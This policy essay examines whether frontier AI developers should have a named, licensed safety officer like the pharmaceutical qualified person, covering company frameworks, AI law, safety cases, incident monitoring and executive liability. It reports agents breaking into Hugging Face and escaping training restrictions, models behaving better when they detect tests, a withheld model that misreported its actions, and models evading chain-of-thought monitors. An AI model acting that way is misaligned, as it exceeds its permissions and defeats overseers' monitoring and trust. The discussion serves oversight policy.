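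OpenAI's safety leadership changed quickly in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI disputed this. In *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The quoted statement did not mention a head of preparedness, although the May framework lists that post.

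According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework that same week, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and a new model neared the company's critical threshold for cyber risk.

Companies often reorganise, and the new structure may be better. But under the EU reform, a medicines manufacturer must tell the authority immediately if it replaces a QP unexpectedly. No AI law appears to have a similar rule for a head of safety, so outsiders had to work out from conflicting press reports who was in charge.

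Public authorities have obtained one promise about the conduct of individuals at OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has followed the company's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation. In the group's view, the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This rule restricts the reasons directors may act on, but it doesn't make any of them vouch for a model. It would also be hard to enforce, since a director who approves a release for revenue can usually describe it as good for the mission.

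### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies' published frameworks from 2025 contain no equivalent of the RSO. Google DeepMind refers serious risks to internal councils, including one on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Meta leaves release decisions to senior leaders. xAI planned to make a "risk owner" responsible for reducing each main danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. A risk owner is an identifiable person, but covers only one danger and has no stated power to stop a release. All three companies may have changed these arrangements since.

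| Company | Nearest post or body | Who appoints | Who can overrule | Does a regulator recognise the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | No procedure for overruling, but none to prevent replacement | No |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The company, with one-year terms for its leaders | Management, under board oversight | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal safety councils | The company | Presumably senior management | No |
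| Meta (2025) | Senior leaders | The company | Presumably the chief executive | No |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | The company | Presumably the chief executive | No |

### What AI law requires, and of whom

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, which in practice is a company. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm to the public or the economy) and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no corresponding fine for the employee who ran the risk assessment.

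The Commission published a more detailed code of practice for these models in July 2025. Developers can choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter contains the closest thing in AI law to a required safety officer. Signatories must give someone responsibility for each of these:

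- oversight of systemic risks, through a board committee or another independent body
- management of the risks, by the executives whose part of the business creates them
- support and monitoring, by at least one executive who does not run that part of the business, such as a chief risk officer
- assurance that the system works, for example by the head of internal audit.

The executive in charge of support and monitoring resembles a QPPV, because both look after a system that other people operate. The code is stricter than medicines law about independence, since it keeps this executive out of the part of the business that creates the risk. If Anthropic's RSO also runs its research, as Kaplan's two titles suggested in 2024, the company would probably need someone else in this role. But the code does not require the executive to have a particular education, get a regulator's approval, or certify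 anything. The Commission's AI Office can see how a company has allocated responsibility because signatories must give it their full safety framework.

The AI Act also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, who may be a person or a firm. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. Like the French *pharmacien responsable*, the representative has to bring a problem to the authority. However, the representative works outside the company and relies mostly on documents that the provider supplies. A company whose European subsidiary is the provider, such as OpenAI, does not need a representative.

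American state laws similarly place duties on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance, and to report critical safety incidents. It lets them decide who does the work. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 also appears to place duties on developers rather than on individual employees.

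| Instrument | Whom it binds | Time limit for a first incident report | Maximum penalty | Named individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | No |
| EU code of practice | Signatory company | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own; the Act's fines apply | An executive for support and monitoring |
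| California SB 53 | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

These penalties differ greatly in size. OpenAI's annual revenue was running at about $40 billion in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, while 3% of a year's revenue would be $1.2 billion. A Californian penalty alone is therefore unlikely to change a release decision, though the publicity might.

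SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include an RSO or a head of safety. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

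This protection also applies to reports to a manager, so a safety officer who refuses to approve a model and emails the chief executive the reasons may have made a protected report. A QP who does the same is less certain of protection under the EU's whistleblower directive. The Californian rule has a high threshold because the Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An officer who foresees ten deaths would have to rely on a breach of the Act or on other employment law for protection.

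The US federal government has relied on promises from AI developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ETV Bharat reports that the administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and the accord fits that policy. The executives signed for their companies, and none of them took on personal liability for a model.

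Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not include a named officer among the five principles of his December 2026 proposal, which concern what companies and regulators must do. The principles include independent testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under the proposal, regulators could block a model's release, or even its training inside a company.

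### Named officers in other technology law

Many technology companies have to appoint a data protection officer under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company must give the officer's contact details to the data protection authority, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job or give them other duties that conflict with it. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so had to supervise departments they ran.

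A data protection officer advises the company and monitors whether it complies, but the company remains responsible for complying and can reject the advice. The GDPR doesn't provide for fines on the officer personally. A QP is in almost the opposite position, because a QP can block a batch and face sanctions but has little special protection against the employer.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a compliance function at online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google, Meta and X therefore already have one for services such as YouTube, Instagram and X. The head of this function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, and the company must give that person's name to the Commission and the national regulator. The company can't remove the head without the management body's approval, which prevents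 a product director from doing so alone but doesn't protect the head from the board.

The Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the Act sets no fine for the officer. The officer's job concerns the platform's risks, so if Google trains a model and uses it only inside the company, YouTube's compliance officer has no obvious duty to look at it.

China goes further in punishing individuals. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires companies that handle enough personal data to appoint a person responsible for protecting it and report that person's name to the authorities. In serious cases, regulators can fine the people directly responsible for a violation up to 1 million yuan and temporarily bar them from senior posts or from the data protection role.

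In the best-known case, in 2022, regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaches of this law and two others, and fined its chairman and president 1 million yuan each. The case did not involve the privacy officer. Fining the people who ran the company makes sense if they decided how it used data. It may also do more than fining the privacy officer would to get that officer the staff they ask for.

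China's algorithm filings are a weaker example. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require some providers to file details including their name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The list in the rules does not include a responsible individual. The online form reportedly includes a field for one, but naming someone does little to make that person accountable unless some rule gives them duties or powers.

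### Against the two qualified persons

The table compares these officers with the QP and QPPV. "Legal protection" means protection from dismissal or other retaliation for doing the job.

| Officer | Does the law require a regulator to have the name? | Legal protection | Can they block a release alone? | Personal sanction linked to the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QP | Yes | General whistleblower law | Yes | Suspension, and more in some countries |
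| QPPV | Yes | General whistleblower law | No | Depends on national law |
| Data protection officer | Yes | Specific ban on dismissal or penalty | No | None in the GDPR |
| Head of compliance, Digital Services Act | Yes | Board must approve removal | No | None in the Act |
| China's personal information officer | Yes | None specific to the post | No | Fine or ban, if directly responsible |
| Risk executive, EU code of practice | Only through the company's framework | General whistleblower law | No | None in the code |
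| Anthropic's RSO | No | California's whistleblower law | Apparently, under company policy | None |

Existing law contains most of what a regulator would need to create a role like the QPPV for AI. The code of practice provides for an independent executive, the Digital Services Act has rules for involving the board in a dismissal and for notifying the regulator, and the deadlines for reporting incidents are often shorter than the 15 days allowed for a serious drug reaction. The regulator would still have to specify what the officer must know and require the company to keep the post filled at all times.

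An equivalent of the QP is much further away, because a QP's power comes from a rule about releasing the product. If a factory's only QP resigns, the company can't lawfully release another batch until it has a replacement. None of these laws makes an AI developer whose head of safety resigns wait for a successor before it releases a model. Anthropic's own policy might make it wait for a new RSO, but its board could change the policy over a weekend, as long as it consulted the trust and published the new version by the time it took effect.

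## What could a named safety officer at an AI developer certify?

A QP certifies a batch by identifying it, declaring that it complies with an approved description, and signing and dating the certificate. An AI developer could easily copy this format, but giving each part the backing it has in medicine would be much harder.

| Part of the certificate | In medicine | Possible AI counterpart | Does it transfer? |
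|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One batch | A model version, with its safeguards and permitted access | Fairly well |
| Standard | The marketing authorisation and GMP | The developer's own framework, a safety case or an outside standard | Badly |
| Evidence | Production records, tests on samples, audits | Evaluations, training records, attempts to break the safeguards | Partly |
| Moment | Before sale, or before use in a trial | Before training continues, before staff use the model, before release | Yes, but it takes several certificates |
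| Signature | One QP, in fixed words, in a register | One officer, in fixed words, in a register | Easily |

### A model version and what surrounds it

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and every copy is identical. Software can quickly confirm that two files match, so nobody needs to sample the copies as a laboratory samples tablets.

A model's weights only partly determine what it can do. A model that can run code and reach the internet can cause more harm than the same model in a chat window, and a filter against dangerous requests gives no protection when it is switched off. The certificate would therefore have to specify the model version, the filters and monitoring around it, the tools it may use, and who may have access to it.

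The certificate would also need to expire because a model, unlike a tablet, can become more capable as users find better ways to use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an assessment that allows for a year of improvement in how people prompt a model and connect it to other software, and for a limited amount of further training. After that, the developer has to make a new assessment.

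Checking that the running system matches the tested one would be a substantive task for a safety officer. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Later that year, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. Both cases resemble the mixer that stopped early. An officer could reasonably be held accountable for catching such departures, which is similar to what a QP already does.

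The bigger question about a model is whether its design is acceptable. For a medicine, the regulator answers that question before the QP sees a batch, so asking an officer to certify that a model is safe means asking a company employee to do the regulator's job. The officer's mistakes would also have wider effects than a QP's, because a QP who makes a mistake releases one bad batch, while an officer who wrongly approves a model approves every copy of it.

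### The developer's own framework as the standard

The QP in the earlier example could refuse a batch with an assay of 94.6% because a regulator had set the limit at 95%. No regulator has approved a comparable description of any frontier model. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs concedes that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for these risks.

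The simplest option is for the officer to certify that the developer has followed its own published safety framework for the model being released. This would have some value because someone would have to read the framework closely before each release, and California can fine large developers that don't follow theirs.

A safety officer's signature would be meaningless if the developer's commitments were vague. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An officer who certified that this had happened would be giving an opinion, because "sufficiently minimized" sets no limit that the model could be tested against.

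OpenAI is not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The benchmark is demanding, the scoring is partly subjective, and several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not come only from the field being young.

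Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. An officer could truthfully certify that a company had considered a pause even if it had given the idea only brief thought before continuing development. Annex 16 also uses "may consider", but it lets a QP make an exception only after the batch has met fixed conditions.

### A safety case as the standard

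A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case has four parts:

- the scope, meaning the system, its setting and the assumptions under which the case holds
- the objectives, such as keeping a risk below a stated level
- the arguments that the system meets the objectives
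- the evidence for those arguments.

The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. The developer must show that staff followed the company's framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million a year or higher. This is a numerical limit, like the limit on an assay, but nobody could confirm by observation that a model meets it. To be 95% sure from experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event (3 ÷ 0.0000001). The case therefore has to rest on an argument, and Buhl and colleagues argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause a disaster even if it tries.

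This argument no longer holds once the model becomes capable enough. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would work, or that the model would not use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to show this reliably for more dangerous systems.

The officer's signature could mean that they find the whole argument convincing, which is a lot to promise about a poorly understood technology. It could instead mean that the evidence is genuine, that a competent person has tried to refute the argument, and that its assumptions still hold. An officer can fairly take the blame if this narrower promise proves false, because they could have checked it.

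Even the narrower promise can be empty. An RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that preparing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The independent adviser supported the work without reading the reports. Buhl and colleagues note the wider criticism that safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although most practitioners think they are effective.

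OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 contains a partial remedy. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a colleague who did not help write the case would have to look for flaws in its argument and write a dissent report, to which the training team would have to respond. Senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then examine the case. Any one of them could veto the training run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure that this would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI did all of it.

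The vetoes would give the head of safety something close to a QP's power to refuse, but the senior leader in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case. That person knows the run best and has the strongest reason to want it to continue. A regulator that wanted a QP for AI would do better to require the head of safety to sign the safety case and keep the run's leader responsible for the accuracy of the evidence.

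### An outside technical standard

An external standard would be the closest equivalent to a marketing authorisation. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The planned body is modelled on FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It would support outside testing before deployment, set norms for reporting incidents and accredit auditors (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The founders hoped to start it by early 2027, but had not settled who would have to join or whether it would test models itself.

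An officer who signed against such a standard would certify that the company had tested the model by an agreed method and that the results fell within agreed limits. A QP certifies something very similar. The signature would be meaningless if the companies under test set lenient limits, or if the method measured the wrong thing.

The second problem already appears in a proposal from OpenAI, which wants developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.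 The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

OpenAI's plan for international standards would not produce an approved description of each model either. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company does not intend the standards as a system for licensing or approving models. They would give an officer a common way to measure models, but governments would still have to decide which results are acceptable.

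A voluntary standard could still matter in court. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American judges ask what was reasonable, not only what was customary. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved, so the court found a breach of the duty of care.

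### How much a test result can prove

Whatever the standard, the officer would rely heavily on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Unlike a medicine, a model might behave better because it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Needham and colleagues, the best model scored 0.83 at distinguishing test conversations from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported the same year that models were less likely to act covertly when they believed they were in a test.

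Test results can badly mislead an officer if the model recognises when it is being tested, as some invented figures show. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1% of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance that it passes 300 of them without a breach is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If it instead recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, its breach rate in tests falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a clean record rises to 0.999^300, or about 74%. An officer who sees 300 clean results cannot tell from them alone whether the model recognised the tests.

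OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set a level at which this blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The limit would help most with models that state in writing that they may be being tested, because unstated recognition would be harder to count.

Capability tests also become less useful as models improve. To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs a test that the model fails. Once models pass nearly all of a test, it no longer shows the limits of their abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The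 employees may well have been right, but a QP could not certify a batch of medicine on the basis of colleagues' opinions.

Some dangers also have no test yet. Most of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues examined scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. These companies could end up in the same position as the QPs who certified contaminated valsartan, who had good results from every test they ran but no test for the impurity.

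Evaluations give an officer much better reasons to refuse certification than to grant it. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without asking the user's permission. A model that deceives people even in tests gives good grounds for refusal but, for the reasons above, a clean result is weaker evidence for certifying. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also a poor substitute for a fixed limit, because each model in a series could be only slightly worse than the one before, and the last could still be much worse than the first.

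### When the officer would have to sign

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had not released the system involved. An officer who only certified models before public release would not yet have had to certify it, and the break-in would still have happened.

Certificates can still be useful for AI, but they have to come earlier. EU law requires a QP to certify trial medicines before volunteers take them, for much the same reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable.

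Some developers had planned for this before the incident, at least in their written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But much of the thinking about safety cases has focused on release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "to deploy in a given context", and Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example.

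In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls turning these documents into full safety cases an aspiration. The paper's guidelines cover only this kind of training, not later use of the model by staff or the public. By November, the company required a safety review at each step from research to internal use to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

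Tests are supposed to provide the evidence for certifying a model, so certifying it before anyone has tested it seems circular. Drug developers deal with this problem by starting with laboratory work and then giving low doses to a few volunteers. AI developers can also start with smaller runs, as OpenAI did in August while it kept its largest planned run on hold.

Before a test, the officer would certify that the model cannot get out, whatever it tries. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access, and has its strongest models try to escape from the training environment. An officer could check whether the environment has a live internet connection, whether the last escape attempt succeeded, and whether staff have changed the network since. This certificate would therefore have a clearer standard than the one at release, when the officer has to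 judge how the model will behave among millions of users.

A certificate could be wrong even under a clearer standard. In September, weeks after OpenAI tightened its research systems, an agent in training found a gap in the internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. An officer who had certified the systems' isolation in August might have been wrong despite doing every check.

For this reason, the certificate should lapse when something changes. Under the September guidelines, a new problem that might invalidate a safety case, such as a security hole, would trigger a plan to pause every run that depends on that safety case. Withdrawing a certificate could work better for AI than for tablets, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, so refusing the certificate before release would be the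 last chance to stop such a model.

With these limits in mind, an officer could honestly sign a certificate like this one today:

- The model and safeguards now running are the ones that the testers examined.
- Staff have completed every evaluation that the company promised, and the records include the failures.
- Someone outside the training team has challenged the safety case in writing, and the team has answered.
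- The test environment has withstood attempts to break out since its last change.
- The officer knows of no result or incident that undermines any of these statements.

An officer could certify everything on the list without certifying that the model is safe. A QP's certificate is just as narrow, but it depends on a regulator's approval of the medicine. If no regulator has approved the model, the officer's certificate could reassure the public more than it should.

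### An officer for incidents

The AI counterpart of a QPPV would be responsible for a system that collects reports of harm, monitors how models behave, and notifies the authorities and the victims when something goes wrong. This job transfers more easily because the officer would only have to decide whether the company would notice, record and report any harm a model did, not whether the model is safe enough.

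The July incident shows why the job is needed. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. A better monitoring system might have shortened that four-day delay, but a release certificate could not have.

OpenAI has since built much of what such an officer would oversee. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's activity as it works and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about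 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

A safety officer could have a more complete record than a QPPV has. A developer can record everything a model does on the developer's own servers, whereas a drug company learns of a reaction only if somebody reports it, and most people don't. OpenAI's guidelines call for storing records so that nobody can alter them afterwards, which would serve the same purpose as the QP's register.

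The difficulty is the volume of alarms. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, producing 10,000 false alarms a day. If each took half an hour to review, the company would need 625 people working eight-hour days. If automated investigators correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about six people could handle the rest. The officer would then have to know how often the investigators dismiss a real incident, which requires people to recheck a sample of the dismissed cases.

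Like the QPPV, the officer would also need to know where to look for safety problems. Roche's unassessed reports were in an insurance programme that its safety system had missed. At an AI developer, the officer would need to know which teams run models with access to tools, and where each team's alerts go. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal uses that involve tools. An officer should check this against the computing bills, which would include use by any team that had forgotten to connect its models to the monitoring system.

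AI does not yet have some of the things that make pharmacovigilance work, including an agreed minimum for a valid report. Lehane writes that OpenAI is still working out which AI incidents federal reporting rules should cover. A workable minimum might be an identifiable reporter, the model version, what the model did, and who suffered harm or whose security it breached. As with medicines, the company should not have to prove that the model caused the harm before reporting the case.

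OpenAI supports one duty that would have applied directly in July. Companies would have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models breach without authorisation during development or testing, if the models materially access, alter or destroy protected systems or confidential information. Under the September guidelines, the company would also publish its findings after investigating a serious case. An officer could be answerable for both even if people disagreed about how dangerous the model is, because a regulator can check whether and when the notice was sent.

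AI developers also have no shared database like EudraVigilance. If three companies each see one agent attempt the same unusual action, none of them can tell it is a pattern. The planned standards body could collect such reports, though it would need members willing to show their failures to competitors.

A model can also evade its monitors, which no drug can do. Much of the monitoring depends on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, so a model that leaves out its intentions is harder to monitor. OpenAI evaluates how easy its models are to monitor during training and before deployment. The officer would have to follow these results as closely as the incidents, because fewer alerts could mean either that the models have improved or that the monitors can no longer detect what the models are doing.

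The officer should have more power than a QPPV. When an alert is unresolved after 30 minutes, somebody has to stop a run that may be costing a great deal of money. If the rules give that decision to the officer, the officer can stop the run without first persuading the head of research.

Even a good system of this kind relies on evidence from harm that has already begun. Pharmacovigilance can protect later patients from a drug that damages the liver only after the first patients have been harmed. This is tolerable for an agent that breaks into one company's servers, because the developer can stop it, tell the victim and fix the weakness. It doesn't work for a harm so large or so fast that there would be nobody left to protect afterwards. To prevent such harms, somebody has to refuse to approve a run before it starts, on the weaker evidence available then.

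## Who would recognise the officer, and who would bear the blame?

In 2024 California almost required a senior executive at each large AI developer to sign for the company's compliance with safety law. The proposal, Senate Bill 1047, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million.

### What the executive would have signed

The June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to send a new state office a yearly certificate of compliance "under penalty of perjury", signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer".

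The perjury clause would not have punished an honest mistake about a model, because in California a person commits perjury only by stating something as true while knowing that it is false. Yet one opponent, the start-up investor Y Combinator, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Legislators replaced the clause with the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in official documents. Brookings doubts that this made much difference, because perjury convictions are rare.

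The version that the California Legislature passed in August kept the signature but required more detail in the statement, which was now addressed to the Attorney General. The statement had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including what they had read, which tests supported the statement and which third parties they had relied on. An executive who had read only a two-page summary would therefore have had to say so or lie. The statement also had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail even if everyone followed it. A QP's certificate includes no such description or assessment.

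However, the first statement was due up to 30 days after the model's release, so an executive could not have stopped the release by refusing to sign. The main penalties also fell on the developer. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. An executive who signed carelessly but honestly probably risked little more than their job.

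Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, does not require such a signature. Amendments to SB 53 also exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading ones, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Prison for executives

Politicians became much more willing to threaten individuals after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, said in September that anyone whose AI does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

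A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. People who violated its bans on superintelligent AI could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the bill's support was unclear and its full text unreleased. The bill would punish people for building something forbidden, which differs from punishing an officer who wrongly certifies something permitted.

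Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a narrower law on hacking. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". But the developer is usually a company, which can't go to prison, so prosecutors would presumably have to link an executive personally to the missing safeguards.

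None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government makes the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

*Giorgos Tsetis* is an opinion article for Fortune by Tsetis (2026), who co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements and now invests in Anthropic and xAI. He wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems, and he leaves open whether these should be civil or criminal. Holding leaders responsible is sensible because they control the budget and a safety officer usually doesn't.

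His evidence is his own experience that personal liability makes a manager worry about risks that aren't on the checklist. The valsartan case is a reason to doubt this, because QPs were personally responsible and still did not look for the impurity.

Personal liability could also arise by accident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, is mainly about companies. But its definition of a developer includes any person who controls such a company "through day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. Read literally, this could make a chief executive, and perhaps a safety officer with power to stop releases, liable alongside the company for all the harm from a catastrophe. The institute probably didn't intend that, because its summary, *Holding AI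 Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes those liable as a small number of companies. A legislature that wanted both this bill and a named safety officer should explicitly exempt the officer.

These proposals draw on laws on perjury, computer crime, food supplements and dangerous activities. The QP and QPPV serve mainly as an analogy.

### No profession to recruit from

Europe could choose its QPs from established professions such as pharmacy and chemistry. But AI safety has no agreed syllabus, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. The profession would also be small. If six developers each needed an officer and two deputies, it would have 18 members, many of whom would have worked with their examiners or competed against them.

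A regulator can license people without waiting for a profession to form. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually, for a particular plant, after a written examination and a practical test that usually includes a simulator. A computer science degree would not show whether someone can find faults in a safety case, so an AI regulator could plant some in an old one, such as the omission of a failed evaluation or a test environment with a live internet connection, and see which ones candidates find.

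The formal conditions could then be modest. A candidate might need a technical degree or equivalent experience, plus three years of testing, securing or auditing advanced models, including at least one year outside the appointing company. Experience could count for more at first, as it did for the earliest QPs. The licence should expire after perhaps two years, because an officer who last studied how to contain a model in 2023 would not have prepared for agents that break into other companies' systems.

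California has begun to set up a system that could be used to examine safety officers. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Whoever vets the auditors could also vet safety officers, since auditors and officers need to read the same evidence. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might have more expertise, but the companies would then influence who is allowed to restrain them.

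Recruiting officers from the developers also brings in people who own shares in those companies. An officer with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 if delaying a release cut their value by 2%. Passing an exam doesn't remove this conflict of interest, so the regulator should require officers to sell their shares before taking the post.

### A scapegoat for the executives

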